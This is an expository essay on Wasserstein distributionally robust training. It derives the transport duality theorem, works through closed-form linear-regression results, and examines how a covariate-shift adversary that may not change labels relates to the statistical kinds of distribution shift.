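# Covariate-shift adversaries and the squared Euclidean cost in Wasserstein robust training

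## Robust training and the price of moving data, up to 2016

Wasserstein distributionally robust training fits a statistical model to do well on the observed data and on every data distribution close to it. It treats fitting as a game in which a learner picks a model and an imaginary adversary then shifts the data to maximize the model's average error, with a penalty based on how far each piece of data moves. The learner wants the model with the smallest error after this shift. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution of mass into another. The method's central theorem dates from 2016. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used that theorem to build a training method for neural networks in which the adversary may change an example's features,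 such as the pixels of an image, but never its label.

### Average loss and the pointwise adversary

Supervised learning starts from examples z = (x, y), where the feature vector x describes a case and the label y is the answer the model should give. For a model with parameters θ, the loss ℓ(θ; z) measures the size of the mistake on each example. In linear regression, the model predicts x·θ and the usual loss is the squared error (y − x·θ)². Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, picks the θ with the smallest average loss over the training examples. It works well as long as future data resemble the training data.

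An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person cannot see the change, but a neural network misclassifies it. The standard method, as Sinha and colleagues describe it, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a step of limited size ε in that direction. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best step under this linear approximation moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient each time, and bring the image back within ε of the original whenever a step takes it too far. Adversarial training defends against these attacks by perturbing the training examples in this way at each update and fitting the model to the perturbed versions.

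Behind these recipes stands one objective, the average over the data of

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; (x + u, y)).

A pointwise adversary can move each example anywhere within a ball of radius ε around it. This limit applies to each example separately, so an image that would be misclassified only at a distance of 1.01ε is safe, and the adversary cannot move it further by leaving another image in place. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations (units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise), so gradient steps may find a bad perturbation and miss a worse one.

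### Transport cost and the Wasserstein ball

A different adversary has a budget for the data as a whole. To define it, we need a cost for moving data, and then a way to measure the cost of changing one distribution into another.

The transport cost c(z, z′) is the price of carrying one unit of probability mass from z to z′. Here it will usually be the squared Euclidean distance ‖x − x′‖². A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. One can read it as a shipping plan, a complete list of how much mass goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

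W_c(P, Q) = min over couplings of P and Q of E[c(Z, Z′)].

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 2, while Q has half at 1 and half at 3. The plan that moves 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 costs 1, because all the mass travels a distance of 1. The crossed plan, which moves 0 to 3 and 2 to 1, costs ½·9 + ½·1 = 5. Every other plan is a mixture of these two and costs between 1 and 5 (3, if the mass at each point is split evenly between the two destinations). So W_c(P, Q) = 1.

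W_c is not strictly a distance when the cost is squared Euclidean distance. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, point out that W_c is a metric if the cost is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Squared distance does not obey it, because the cost of moving from 0 to 2 is 4, while the total cost of moving from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2 is 2. Many writers take the square root of W_c to make it a metric. Without the root, W_c is a mean squared displacement, which makes the algebra below shorter.

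The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P is the set of all distributions Q with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ. The matching root-mean-square displacement is √ρ. With P as above and ρ = 1, the adversary can choose the distribution Q, move the heap at 2 a distance of √2 while leaving the heap at 0 in place (since ½·2 = 1), or move a hundredth of all the mass a distance of 10. A pointwise adversary with ε = 1 can do only the first of these. The Wasserstein adversary can do anything a pointwise adversary with ε = √ρ can do, because the average cost is at most ρ if no example moves further than √ρ. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, place the two on one scale by limiting the p-th power mean of the distances. Setting p = 2 gives the squared-cost adversary, and p = ∞, where only the longest move counts, gives the pointwise one.

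### Distributions on unseen points

Transport came late to robust optimisation. Before then, the most popular way to define a neighbourhood around a distribution was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The divergence of Q from a reference distribution P is infinite if Q puts any mass where P has none. A training set of n examples is a distribution with all its mass on n points, so an adversary inside a divergence ball around it can only reweight those examples. It cannot add a new one, such as a slightly darker version of a training photograph, whatever the ball's finite radius.

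A Wasserstein ball has no such restriction, because W_c depends on how far mass moves, not on whether the destination already had mass. If both heaps in the earlier example shift by a thousandth, W_c is one millionth, but the divergence between the original and shifted versions is infinite, whichever is the reference.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed why this matters in statistics, where the ball around the training set should contain the true distribution behind the data. The divergence ball contains only distributions that give positive probability to every training example. A true distribution with a density gives each individual point probability zero, so the divergence ball cannot contain it. A Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions, and for data without heavy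 tails they gave a radius at which it contains the true distribution with any chosen confidence. When it does, the worst loss within that radius is an upper bound on the model's loss on the true distribution.

That radius is of little use in practice. With unsquared distance and m-dimensional data (m > 2), it shrinks like n^(−1/m) for large sample sizes n, so halving it takes 2^m times as much data, or about a thousand times as much in ten dimensions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves advised choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead.

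Blanchet and Murthy encountered the same defect of divergences when they tried to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin, where the true reserve process differs from the Brownian motion used as a convenient approximation. Relative entropy cannot compare Brownian motion with a process that has piecewise smooth paths, however closely the two agree in practice, but transport cost can. Their paper also contains the result on which the rest of the subject depends.

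### The duality theorem

Fix a model θ, a data distribution P and a radius ρ. The adversary's problem is to find the distribution in the ball with the highest average loss. This looks hopeless as a computation, since the unknown is a whole distribution, an object with infinitely many degrees of freedom. Blanchet and Murthy proved that its value equals that of a much smaller problem:

max over Q with W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(θ; Z)] },

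where

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }.

Strictly, each "max" is a supremum and each "min" an infimum. The number γ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. The function φ_γ, which Sinha and colleagues call the robust surrogate, is the largest value of the loss minus γ times the transport cost that an adversary can reach by moving the data point z₀. The right-hand side involves only the distribution P, which the learner already has. It requires a search over γ and, for each data point, a search over the places to which it might move. The second search is called the inner problem.

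One half of the theorem takes a few lines. Let Z₀ be a data point and Z the place where the adversary puts it, under any plan with average cost at most ρ. Add to the adversary's loss the value of the unspent budget at price γ. This can only raise the total:

E[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ E[ℓ(θ; Z)] + γ(ρ − E[c(Z, Z₀)]) = γρ + E[ℓ(θ; Z) − γ c(Z, Z₀)].

The last expectation is an average over data points, and each term involves only one data point and its destination. Under a budget, the choices of destination would depend on each other, because cost incurred on one data point leaves less for the others, but a fixed price lets each destination be chosen independently. The average is therefore largest when every data point goes to the destination that maximizes its own term. This maximum is E_P[φ_γ], so γρ + E_P[φ_γ] is an upper bound on the worst loss for every γ.

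For any budget ρ > 0, some price γ makes the bound exact because V(ρ), the worst average loss at budget ρ, is concave. Given two plans, the adversary can apply the first to half the mass at every data point and the second to the other half, which yields the average of the two losses at the average of the two costs. Since V is concave, some straight line touches its curve at ρ and never passes below it. Let γ be the slope of that line. The line's height at zero budget is the largest value of V(ρ′) − γρ′ over all budgets ρ′. This is the most an adversary can gain if it can move data as far as it likes at price γ, namely E_P[φ_γ]. The line's height at ρ is therefore γρ + E_P[φ_γ], which equals V(ρ) because the line touches the curve there. The price γ is thus the rate at which the worst loss rises for each extra unit of budget.

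Blanchet and Murthy's own proof is much longer because it covers costs with jumps and data that are whole random paths. They require the loss to be upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point but not down) and to have a finite average under P. A few days after their first version, Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt posted an independent proof in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), for costs that are a power of a metric. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the theorem to an adversary with several budgets at once, each with its own cost.

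#### Four examples near a boundary

For example, a classifier correctly labels four examples at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 from its decision boundary, each with a quarter of the probability mass. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and a point on the boundary counts as a mistake. Under the squared Euclidean cost, the transport costs of moving the examples to the boundary are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 1 per unit of mass.

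With a budget of ρ = 0.05, the adversary can flip the nearest example, which uses 0.04/4 = 0.01, and the next nearest, which uses the remaining 0.16/4 = 0.04. The worst error rate is 50 per cent. The pointwise adversary with the same root-mean-square allowance, ε = √0.05 ≈ 0.22, can flip only the nearest example, for an error rate of 25 per cent.

We can also compute the worst-case loss by putting a penalty γ on transport cost. Flipping an example then increases the penalized loss only if γ times its cost is below 1, so φ_γ equals 1 minus γ times the cost, or zero if that is negative. At γ = 5, the four surrogate values are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and γρ is also 0.25, so the sum is 0.5, as the theorem requires. The sum is 0.65 at γ = 10 and 0.57 at γ = 2, which are valid but loose upper bounds.

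With a budget of 0.03, the adversary can move the nearest example to the boundary and have 0.02 left, half of what it needs to move the next one. It therefore splits the next example's mass, moving half to the boundary and leaving half in place, for an error rate of 37.5 per cent. The resulting distribution has five points, one more than the data. Gao and Kleywegt showed more generally that with N data points, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one on at most N + 1 points.

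#### When the adversary spends everything

Blanchet and Murthy's theorem also describes the worst-case distribution, if there is one. The adversary moves the mass at each data point to maximisers of that point's inner problem. If the best γ is positive, the adversary uses the entire budget. The best γ can be zero only if the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest, so that a larger budget would not increase the expected loss.

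If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, every φ_γ is infinite, and so is the worst-case loss for any radius above zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with all the data at 0, a loss of z², and a transport cost equal to unsquared distance. Moving a fraction b/t of the mass to t uses a budget of b for any t, but the average loss is (b/t)·t² = bt, which grows without limit as t increases. With squared distance, the same budget allows only a fraction b/t² to be moved, and the average loss is b. The transport cost must therefore grow at least as fast as the loss, which rules out unsquared distance for linear regression.

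### Fixing the budget or fixing the price

Given the theorem, the learner can solve either a constrained problem or a penalised one. In the constrained problem, the learner fixes ρ and minimises the worst loss over the ball, which by duality means minimising γρ + E_P[φ_γ(θ; Z)] over θ and γ together. In the penalised problem, the learner fixes γ and minimises E_P[φ_γ(θ; Z)] over θ alone.

The constrained problem is easier to interpret because its radius limits how far the features may move, in root mean square. A penalty of 5 units of loss per unit of squared distance has little intuitive meaning, and that meaning changes whenever the loss or the features are rescaled. But in the constrained problem, γ is an unknown. Its best value depends on θ, shifts during training, and may settle where the inner problem is hard to solve.

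With the price γ fixed, the objective is an ordinary average over data points with φ_γ in place of ℓ. The learner draws an example, finds its worst displacement under γ, and takes a gradient step on the loss at the displaced example. Sinha and colleagues choose this problem and do not prescribe ρ, so how far the data move is a result of training that the learner can measure afterwards. For a given model, γ and the radius ρ trace out the same curve V, but the correspondence between them need not be one to one. In the example with four points, the adversary uses a radius of 0.05 for every γ between about 2.8 and 6.25. When γ is 6.25, it does equally well with a radius of 0.01 or 0.05 and has no particular reason to stop at 0.03.

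### Losses with a convex reformulation before 2017

Duality makes the adversary's problem smaller but not necessarily easy, because the inner problem may still have many local maxima. The work of 2015 and 2016 dealt with losses for which the inner problem can be solved analytically or with a convex solver.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn treated losses that are the largest of finitely many functions, each concave in the data. One example is the hinge loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − y x·θ), which is the larger of two affine functions of x. For these losses, the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball with unsquared distance is the optimal value of a finite convex program. If the functions are affine and the distance is the sum or the maximum of the absolute coordinate differences, the program is linear. Earlier solvers for general losses had relied on global optimisation, which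 took a lot of computation and was not guaranteed to find the optimum.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, applied Wasserstein robust training to logistic regression, with loss log(1 + exp(−y x·θ)) and labels of ±1. Their transport cost is the distance between feature vectors, plus κ if the label is flipped, and the learner's problem becomes a convex program. Their largest instance, with 1,000 training examples, took 9.2 seconds to solve, compared with 2.1 for ordinary logistic regression. As κ goes to infinity, the adversary can change only the features, and the program reduces to minimizing the average loss plus the radius times the norm of θ.

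This follows from the theorem. As a function of x, the logistic loss has a slope of at most ‖θ‖ (in the dual norm, which for Euclidean distance is again the Euclidean norm), and its slope approaches ‖θ‖ far out on the wrong side of the boundary. If γ, the adversary's penalty per unit of distance, is at least ‖θ‖, the adversary gains nothing by moving a data point, and φ_γ = ℓ. If γ is less than ‖θ‖, the adversary can gain without limit by moving the point off to infinity, and φ_γ is infinite. The smallest γ for which φ_γ is finite is therefore ‖θ‖, and the theorem gives the radius times ‖θ‖ plus the average loss. Practitioners had long added such a norm penalty to guard against overfitting, and it is also exact protection against an adversary with a certain budget.

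These results do not extend to neural networks, whose loss as a function of the input is neither concave nor the maximum of a few concave functions. Sinha and colleagues accordingly say that the earlier reformulations are available only for a limited class of convex losses and costs.

### Linear regression in full

Every step has a closed form when the loss is squared error and the transport cost is squared Euclidean distance. Mehrabi and colleagues give the derivation for an adversary who may move only the features.

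Start with one data point (x₀, y₀) and its residual r = y₀ − x₀·θ. Moving x₀ at right angles to θ costs something and leaves the prediction where it was, so the best move runs along θ, in the direction that enlarges the residual. A move of length s raises it to |r| + s‖θ‖ and costs γs². The adversary therefore maximises

(|r| + s‖θ‖)² − γs² = r² + 2|r|‖θ‖s − (γ − ‖θ‖²)s².

Everything depends on the sign of the last bracket. If γ < ‖θ‖², the loss rises faster than the bill, and φ_γ is infinite. If γ > ‖θ‖², the expression is a downward parabola with its peak at s = |r|‖θ‖/(γ − ‖θ‖²), and substituting this gives

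φ_γ = γr²/(γ − ‖θ‖²).

At γ = ‖θ‖² exactly, the quadratic term vanishes, the rest grows without limit in s, and φ_γ is infinite again unless r = 0. (Mehrabi and colleagues write the finite formula as holding at equality too. The slip does no harm, since the best price lies strictly above ‖θ‖² whenever the model makes any errors.)

Above the threshold, then, the surrogate is just the squared residual multiplied by a constant. Let R be the mean squared error on the unperturbed data, and let ε be the root-mean-square radius, so that ρ = ε². The theorem asks for the γ that minimises

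γε² + γR/(γ − ‖θ‖²).

Put γ = ‖θ‖² + t. The expression becomes ε²‖θ‖² + R + ε²t + R‖θ‖²/t, and the last two terms have their smallest sum when they are equal, at t = √R‖θ‖/ε. So the best price is γ = ‖θ‖² + √R‖θ‖/ε, and the worst risk is

ε²‖θ‖² + R + 2ε√R‖θ‖ = (√R + ε‖θ‖)².

For example, if ‖θ‖ = 1, R = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, then ρ = 0.25. The optimal γ is 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2, and the worst risk is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, four times the ordinary error. At γ = 2, each example moves by s = |r|, which doubles its residual and so quadruples its loss. The average squared distance moved is the average of r², which is 0.25, the whole budget. The table shows the results for other values of γ.

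| Price γ | Upper bound on the worst risk at ρ = 0.25 | Budget the adversary spends at this price | Risk it reaches by doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 0.063 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.016 | 0.39 |

The second column is lowest at γ = 2, where the transport cost equals the radius being considered. Each row also gives the exact worst-case risk for a different radius. At γ = 1.5, for instance, the worst-case risk within ρ = 1 is 2.25. As γ decreases towards 1, the transport cost grows without limit.

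The Wasserstein adversary gives each example a displacement s proportional to |r|, so the examples that the model already predicts badly move furthest. A pointwise adversary can move every example by the same distance ε, and its worst risk is the average of (|r| + ε‖θ‖)². If all residuals have the same size, the two adversaries raise the risk equally. If half the residuals are zero and the other half have r² = 0.5, then R = 0.25, and with ε‖θ‖ = 0.5 the pointwise adversary raises the risk to about 0.85, while the Wasserstein adversary raises it to 1.

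The learner responds by minimising the worst-case risk, (√R + ε‖θ‖)². This is the same as minimising √R + ε‖θ‖, so the learner trades accuracy for a smaller θ. Mehrabi and colleagues solve this problem for data that follow a linear model with true coefficients θ₀, noise of variance σ² and uncorrelated features of unit variance, and find that the robust solution is θ₀ shrunk towards zero. With ‖θ₀‖ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, their equations give a shrinkage factor of about 0.71. This shrinkage raises the ordinary risk from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowers the worst-case risk from 1 to 0.87. More data would not remove the trade-off, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

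The formula is also closely related to the square-root LASSO, an estimator for problems where only a few predictors matter. If the transport cost is the square of the largest coordinate change instead of the squared Euclidean distance, ‖θ‖ becomes the sum of the absolute coefficients, and √R + ε‖θ‖ becomes the square-root LASSO objective. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) compares a Wasserstein-based choice of the penalty weight with cross-validation in simulations with 600 predictors. With 700 training examples, the mean squared test error was 103 for the Wasserstein choice, 100 for cross-validation and 699 for ordinary least squares. With 3,500 examples, the errors were 96, 99 and 102. The radius can therefore be a useful penalty weight, though most of the gain over least squares with 700 examples came from having a penalty at all.

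Linear regression is misleadingly easy in one respect. As long as R is positive, the best price ‖θ‖² + √R‖θ‖/ε lies above the threshold ‖θ‖² for every radius, however large. Above the threshold the inner problem is concave and has a single peak, so the learner can find the worst case exactly at any level of robustness.

For a neural network, the best price γ can fall below the threshold above which the inner problem is concave. Suppose the loss stays between 0 and some ceiling M, as a fixed network's loss does on images whose pixel values have a fixed range. The worst-case curve V is concave and also stays between 0 and M, so its slope at radius ρ is at most M/ρ. That slope is the best price, which must therefore fall below any fixed positive threshold as the radius grows. In regression, the minimisation over γ never goes below the concavity threshold because the surrogate is infinite there.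 For the network, the surrogate stays finite and the duality theorem still holds, but each data point's inner problem may now have many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest.

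## A cost on features alone: the adversary defined in 2017

Sinha and colleagues wrote the rule that labels never change into the transport cost itself. For two examples z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′), the cost is

c(z, z′) = c_x(x, x′) + ∞·1{y ≠ y′}.

The indicator 1{y ≠ y′} is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, and ∞·0 counts as 0. Moving the features costs c_x, and changing the label costs infinitely much, so an adversary with a finite budget can't change it. In the experiments c_x is ‖x − x′‖². Statisticians call features covariates, so Sinha and colleagues call an adversary with this cost a covariate-shift adversary. The name is a little unfortunate, because in statistics "covariate shift" refers to a different set of changes.

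### The cost function as a threat model

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker can do. In Wasserstein training, the cost function defines this. An infinite cost rules out a change, a low cost allows it on many examples, and a high but finite cost limits it to a few.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, write the pointwise adversary in the same form, with a cost of 0 for moves up to ε and ∞ for longer ones. They also show that under this cost, a tiny change in the data can sharply change the error rate. In their example, three classes, each with a third of the mass, sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and ε = 1. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, where a classifier can only guess, with an error rate of 2/3. If the third class sits at (−1.001, 0) instead,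 the adversary can no longer move it to the same point as either of the others, and the lowest achievable error rate drops to 1/3. If the cost rose smoothly with distance, the extra 0.001 would only slightly raise the cost of merging all three classes.

### Duality with an infinite cost

The inner problem becomes smaller. A candidate with the wrong label scores minus infinity, so the adversary need only search over features:

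φ_γ(θ; (x₀, y₀)) = max over x of { ℓ(θ; (x, y₀)) − γ c_x(x, x₀) }.

The published argument has a small gap. Sinha and colleagues state the duality theorem for finite, continuous costs, and the appendix that adapts their results to the new cost contains no separate proof of the theorem. Blanchet and Murthy allow discontinuous costs but also assume finite values.

The gap is easy to close because the proof sketched in the previous section also works for infinite costs. A plan within the budget puts no mass on moves of infinite cost. A mixture of two such plans doesn't either, so the worst-case curve is still concave. Staying in place has zero cost, so every data point has at least one destination of finite cost. Only the case γ = 0 needs care, because γ·∞ must be defined as infinite there so that the adversary still cannot relabel.

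The assumptions behind the training guarantees change more visibly. Originally, the cost must be strongly convex in the whole example z (curving upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and the gradient of the loss with respect to z must change at a bounded rate. Neither condition means much for a label such as "cat" or "dog", since there is nothing halfway between the two. The appendix therefore imposes them on the features x alone, with the label held fixed. The curvature bound L then limits only how fast the gradient changes as x moves, and the convergence theorem for training carries over with nearly the same proof.

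### Freeing only some coordinates

An infinite cost keeps the label from changing, and it can do the same for other coordinates of z. Sinha and colleagues suggest this for attacks on a small fixed region of an image, with an infinite cost for changing any pixel outside the region.

In linear regression, suppose the adversary may move only some of the features, and let θ_F contain their coefficients. The derivation in the previous section still holds with θ_F in place of θ, so the worst risk is (√R + ε‖θ_F‖)². With θ = (0.6, 0.8), R = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, an adversary who can move both features raises the risk to 1, while one who can move only the first raises it to (0.5 + 0.3)² = 0.64. With only the first feature movable, the inner problem is concave when the multiplier on the transport cost exceeds 0.36, rather than 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the learner shrinks the coefficient on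 the first feature and leaves the other unchanged.

A fixed region suits an attack whose location is known in advance. Kim and Kwon list one such attack, eyeglasses designed to defeat face recognition, which always sit on the same part of the face. They also list stickers on stop signs, which can go anywhere on the sign. One could handle the stickers with a cost that is finite whenever all the changed pixels fit inside some patch of a given size. The inner problem then splits into a separate search for each patch position, and the learner must take the worst result.

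### Fixed label proportions

At any finite radius, every distribution Q that the adversary can choose has the same label proportions as the reference distribution P. Because W_c(P, Q) is finite, some coupling of P and Q has a finite average cost. Moving any mass from one label to another would make that average infinite, so the coupling pairs only examples with the same label. Each label therefore has the same share of the mass under P and Q.

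The transport problem therefore splits by class, and Kim and Kwon write the total cost as a sum with one term per class. The sum is infinite if a class has a different mass in the two distributions, since no plan can turn a mass of 0.5 into a mass of 0.8.

The classes share one budget, though. If class k makes up a fraction p_k of the data and its examples move a mean squared distance ρ_k, the adversary uses p₁ρ₁ + p₂ρ₂ + … of the budget. With a budget of ρ = 0.05, the adversary can move every example about 0.22. If it uses the whole budget on a class with 1 per cent of the data, it can move each of those examples about 2.2. The average loss rises little because the class is so small, but the classifier may fail on the whole class.

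#### Two masses that meet

Within each class, the adversary can move features as far as its budget allows, and this can change the probability of a label given the features. Suppose half the mass is at x = −1 with label A and half is at x = 1 with label B, so x determines the label. Moving both halves to x = 0 has a transport cost of ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. The two labels are then equally likely at x = 0, so every classifier has an error rate of 50 per cent. Moving both halves to the midpoint is the lowest-cost way to merge the two classes completely. Leaving A in place and moving B to x = −1 would have a cost of ½·4 = 2.

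With a budget ρ below 1, the adversary can move a fraction ρ of each half to x = 0. Every classifier then has an error rate of at least ρ/2, which is 12.5 per cent at ρ = 0.25. The pointwise adversary with the same root-mean-square allowance, ε = 0.5, cannot make the classes overlap.

The example also contradicts a 2015 remark by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues. They wrote that an infinite cost for changing labels leaves only distributions in which the two labels never share a feature vector, and that it therefore expresses a belief that the features determine the label. In the example, however, the two classes share x = 0, and the move costs 1 under their unsquared distance too. An infinite cost instead expresses the belief that every label was recorded correctly.

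### Covariate shift in statistics

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in how often each feature vector occurs, while the probability of each label given the features stays the same. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives this definition and credits it to Shimodaira (2000). For example, a hospital might apply a diagnostic model to older patients than those in the training data, while patients with the same readings still have the same probability of each disease. The usual correction estimates how much more common each feature vector is in the new population than in the old one, and weights the training examples by that ratio.

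The statistical definition fixes the distribution of the label given the features, whereas the cost of Sinha and colleagues fixes the label proportions. A shift can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. In the two-mass example, suppose 80 per cent of the mass is now at x = 1 and 20 per cent at x = −1, still with label B at 1 and label A at −1. This is a covariate shift, and a classifier with its boundary at 0 still makes no mistakes. But W_c is infinite because the share of B has gone from 50 to 80 per cent.

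The adversary can produce the same feature distribution by moving 30 per cent of the mass from −1 to 1, at a cost of 0.3·4 = 1.2. But those examples keep label A, so 37.5 per cent of the examples at x = 1 then have that label.

A Kullback–Leibler ball has the opposite strengths. The 80–20 distribution has a divergence of only 0.19 from the original, while the distribution with all its mass at x = 0 has infinite divergence.

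The cost of Sinha and colleagues permits conditional shift, which *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) describes as a change in the features within each class while the label proportions stay the same. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) describes label shift, where the label proportions change but the features within each class keep their distribution. Label shift typically occurs because something external has altered how common the classes are.

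| Kind of shift | What stays the same | What changes | Possible at a finite radius? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Label given features | Features | Only if the label proportions happen to stay the same |
| Label shift | Features given label | Label proportions | No |
| Conditional shift | Label proportions | Features given label | Yes, if the budget covers it |

Conditional shift is hard to correct by estimation. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* points out that labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one do not generally determine the new distribution within each class. Robust training requires only a limit on the size of the shift, so we can use it without knowing which shift has occurred.

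Fixing the class proportions can matter a good deal in practice. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 per cent of As and 2 per cent of Bs, for an average of 6 per cent when the classes are equally common. In a population with 80 per cent As, its error rate is 8.4 per cent, and no ball of finite radius contains that population. A user who has some idea of the new proportions can reweight the classes and then apply the duality theorem to the reweighted data.

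### When a moved example keeps its label

When the adversary moves x₀ to x, training keeps the label y₀. Whether that label is still correct depends on what the move represents.

The adversary may represent a faulty measurement. Suppose a person writes an 8 and the scanner smudges it. The label was settled before the smudge, so it remains right however far the features move. In the two-mass example, a bad sensor could read 0 for both an A and a B, and the label at 0 would then really be a coin toss. Selvi, Ghassemi and colleagues note in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* that the pointwise training objective also appears in earlier work on noisy features, which assumes no attacker.

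The move may instead represent a new case that really has features x. Its correct label is then the one the true rule gives at x, so keeping y₀ is correct only if x₀ and x have the same true class.

We can check this in an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, because they chose the true rule themselves. They drew points in the plane from a normal distribution and labeled each one inner or outer according to whether it lay within √2 ≈ 1.41 of the origin. They then deleted every point at a distance between 1.09 and 1.84, which left an empty ring between the classes. An inner point must therefore move at least about 0.33 to cross the true boundary, and an outer point at least 0.42, so a pointwise adversary with ε = 0.3 could never change a true class.

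The penalised adversary has no fixed limit on distance, but it moves an example only if the loss rises by at least as much as the penalty. An increase of g therefore allows a move of at most √(g/γ). In this experiment γ was 2 and the inner edge was about 0.33 from the boundary, so the penalty for crossing from that edge is at least about 0.21. This is a weak deterrent, because the logistic loss rises by about 0.69 when the predicted probability of the correct label falls from near 1 to one half.

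A radius ρ instead limits the fraction of the mass that can move a distance r or more to at most ρ/r². Any positive radius still lets some mass cross the true boundary and keep a label that is now wrong. With ρ = 0.01 and r = 0.33, this could happen to up to 9 per cent of the mass.

About 70 per cent of the remaining points belonged to the inner class. Robust training pushed the learned boundary outwards, as Sinha and colleagues expected, since most of the moves that could cause errors start from inside. This adds no errors on data from the same source, because the ring is empty. But if points appeared in the ring, a boundary pushed beyond 1.41 would misclassify some of them under the rule that generated the labels.

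For real images, there is no formula for the true class. Sinha and colleagues took a handwritten 8 and lowered the penalty on the adversary's changes until each of several trained networks misclassified it. The network trained with their own method classified the altered image as a 3, and they judged such mistakes reasonable to the human eye. They count this in the method's favour because it suggests that the network has learned what distinguishes the digits. It is also evidence that the adversary can change the true class when the penalty is low. If a person would call the altered image a 3, labelling it an 8 for training produces a mislabelled example.

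In regression, the assumption almost never holds exactly for new cases. If y equals x·θ₀ plus noise, moving x a distance s along θ₀ changes the expected value of y by s‖θ₀‖, but the adversary leaves y unchanged. A learner trained on such examples does better by relying less on x, which is why the robust solution in the previous section was a shrunken version of θ₀. Shrinking θ₀ is sensible when the features are noisy, but it worsens predictions when the features are measured accurately and come from a new population.

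### A finite price for changing labels

Instead of forbidding label changes, one can charge for them. In the 2015 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, flipping a label costs κ. For logistic regression the worst average loss at radius ρ is then the smallest value, over prices γ ≥ ‖θ‖, of

γρ + average of ℓ(θ; (x, y)) + average of max(0, y x·θ − γκ).

The last term is new. The product y x·θ is the example's margin, which is large and positive when the model is confidently right. Flipping the label raises the logistic loss by the margin, and the penalty for the flip is γκ. With γ = 1 and κ = 2, an example with a margin of 3 adds 1 to the sum, and an example with a margin of 1.5 adds nothing. The adversary never flips the label of a misclassified example, because the model's prediction would then be correct and the loss would fall.

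The learner is thus penalized for overconfidence, which is reasonable if some of the recorded labels are wrong. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as the modeller's trust in the labels. At infinite κ only the norm penalty of the previous section remains, and *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) reports the same result for a wider range of regression and classification models. On this interpretation, anyone who uses an ordinary norm penalty assumes that the labels are exact.

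If changing a label has a finite cost κ, an adversary with a large enough budget can also change the label proportions. When κ is added to the squared feature cost, the 80–20 distribution from the two-mass example has a transport cost of 0.3·(4 + κ), or 1.5 at κ = 1.

If a population is half labelled A and half labelled B, a random sample of 100 examples will fail to split exactly 50–50 about 92% of the time. When the cost of changing a label is infinite, any such mismatch puts the population infinitely far from the sample, so no ball of finite radius around the training data contains it. The coverage guarantee that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave in 2015 therefore has no counterpart for the covariate-shift adversary. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by centring the ball on the population and bounding the sampling error separately.

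Later work uses different costs for sampling error and for attacks. Selvi and colleagues guard against overfitting with a Wasserstein ball around the training data, in which flipping a label has a finite cost κ. A pointwise adversary then perturbs the features of a distribution in that ball. For logistic regression, the problem is still a convex program, with one extra constraint per training example for the flipped label. Kim and Kwon keep the infinite cost of label changes for the adversary, but measure the gap between sample and population with a metric that adds 1 when labels differ. For feature costs such as squared distance, they show that the robust risk of a classifier trained on the sample exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times this gap. With n examples and d ≥ 3 features, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/d), so the bound is of little use for images, where d is large.

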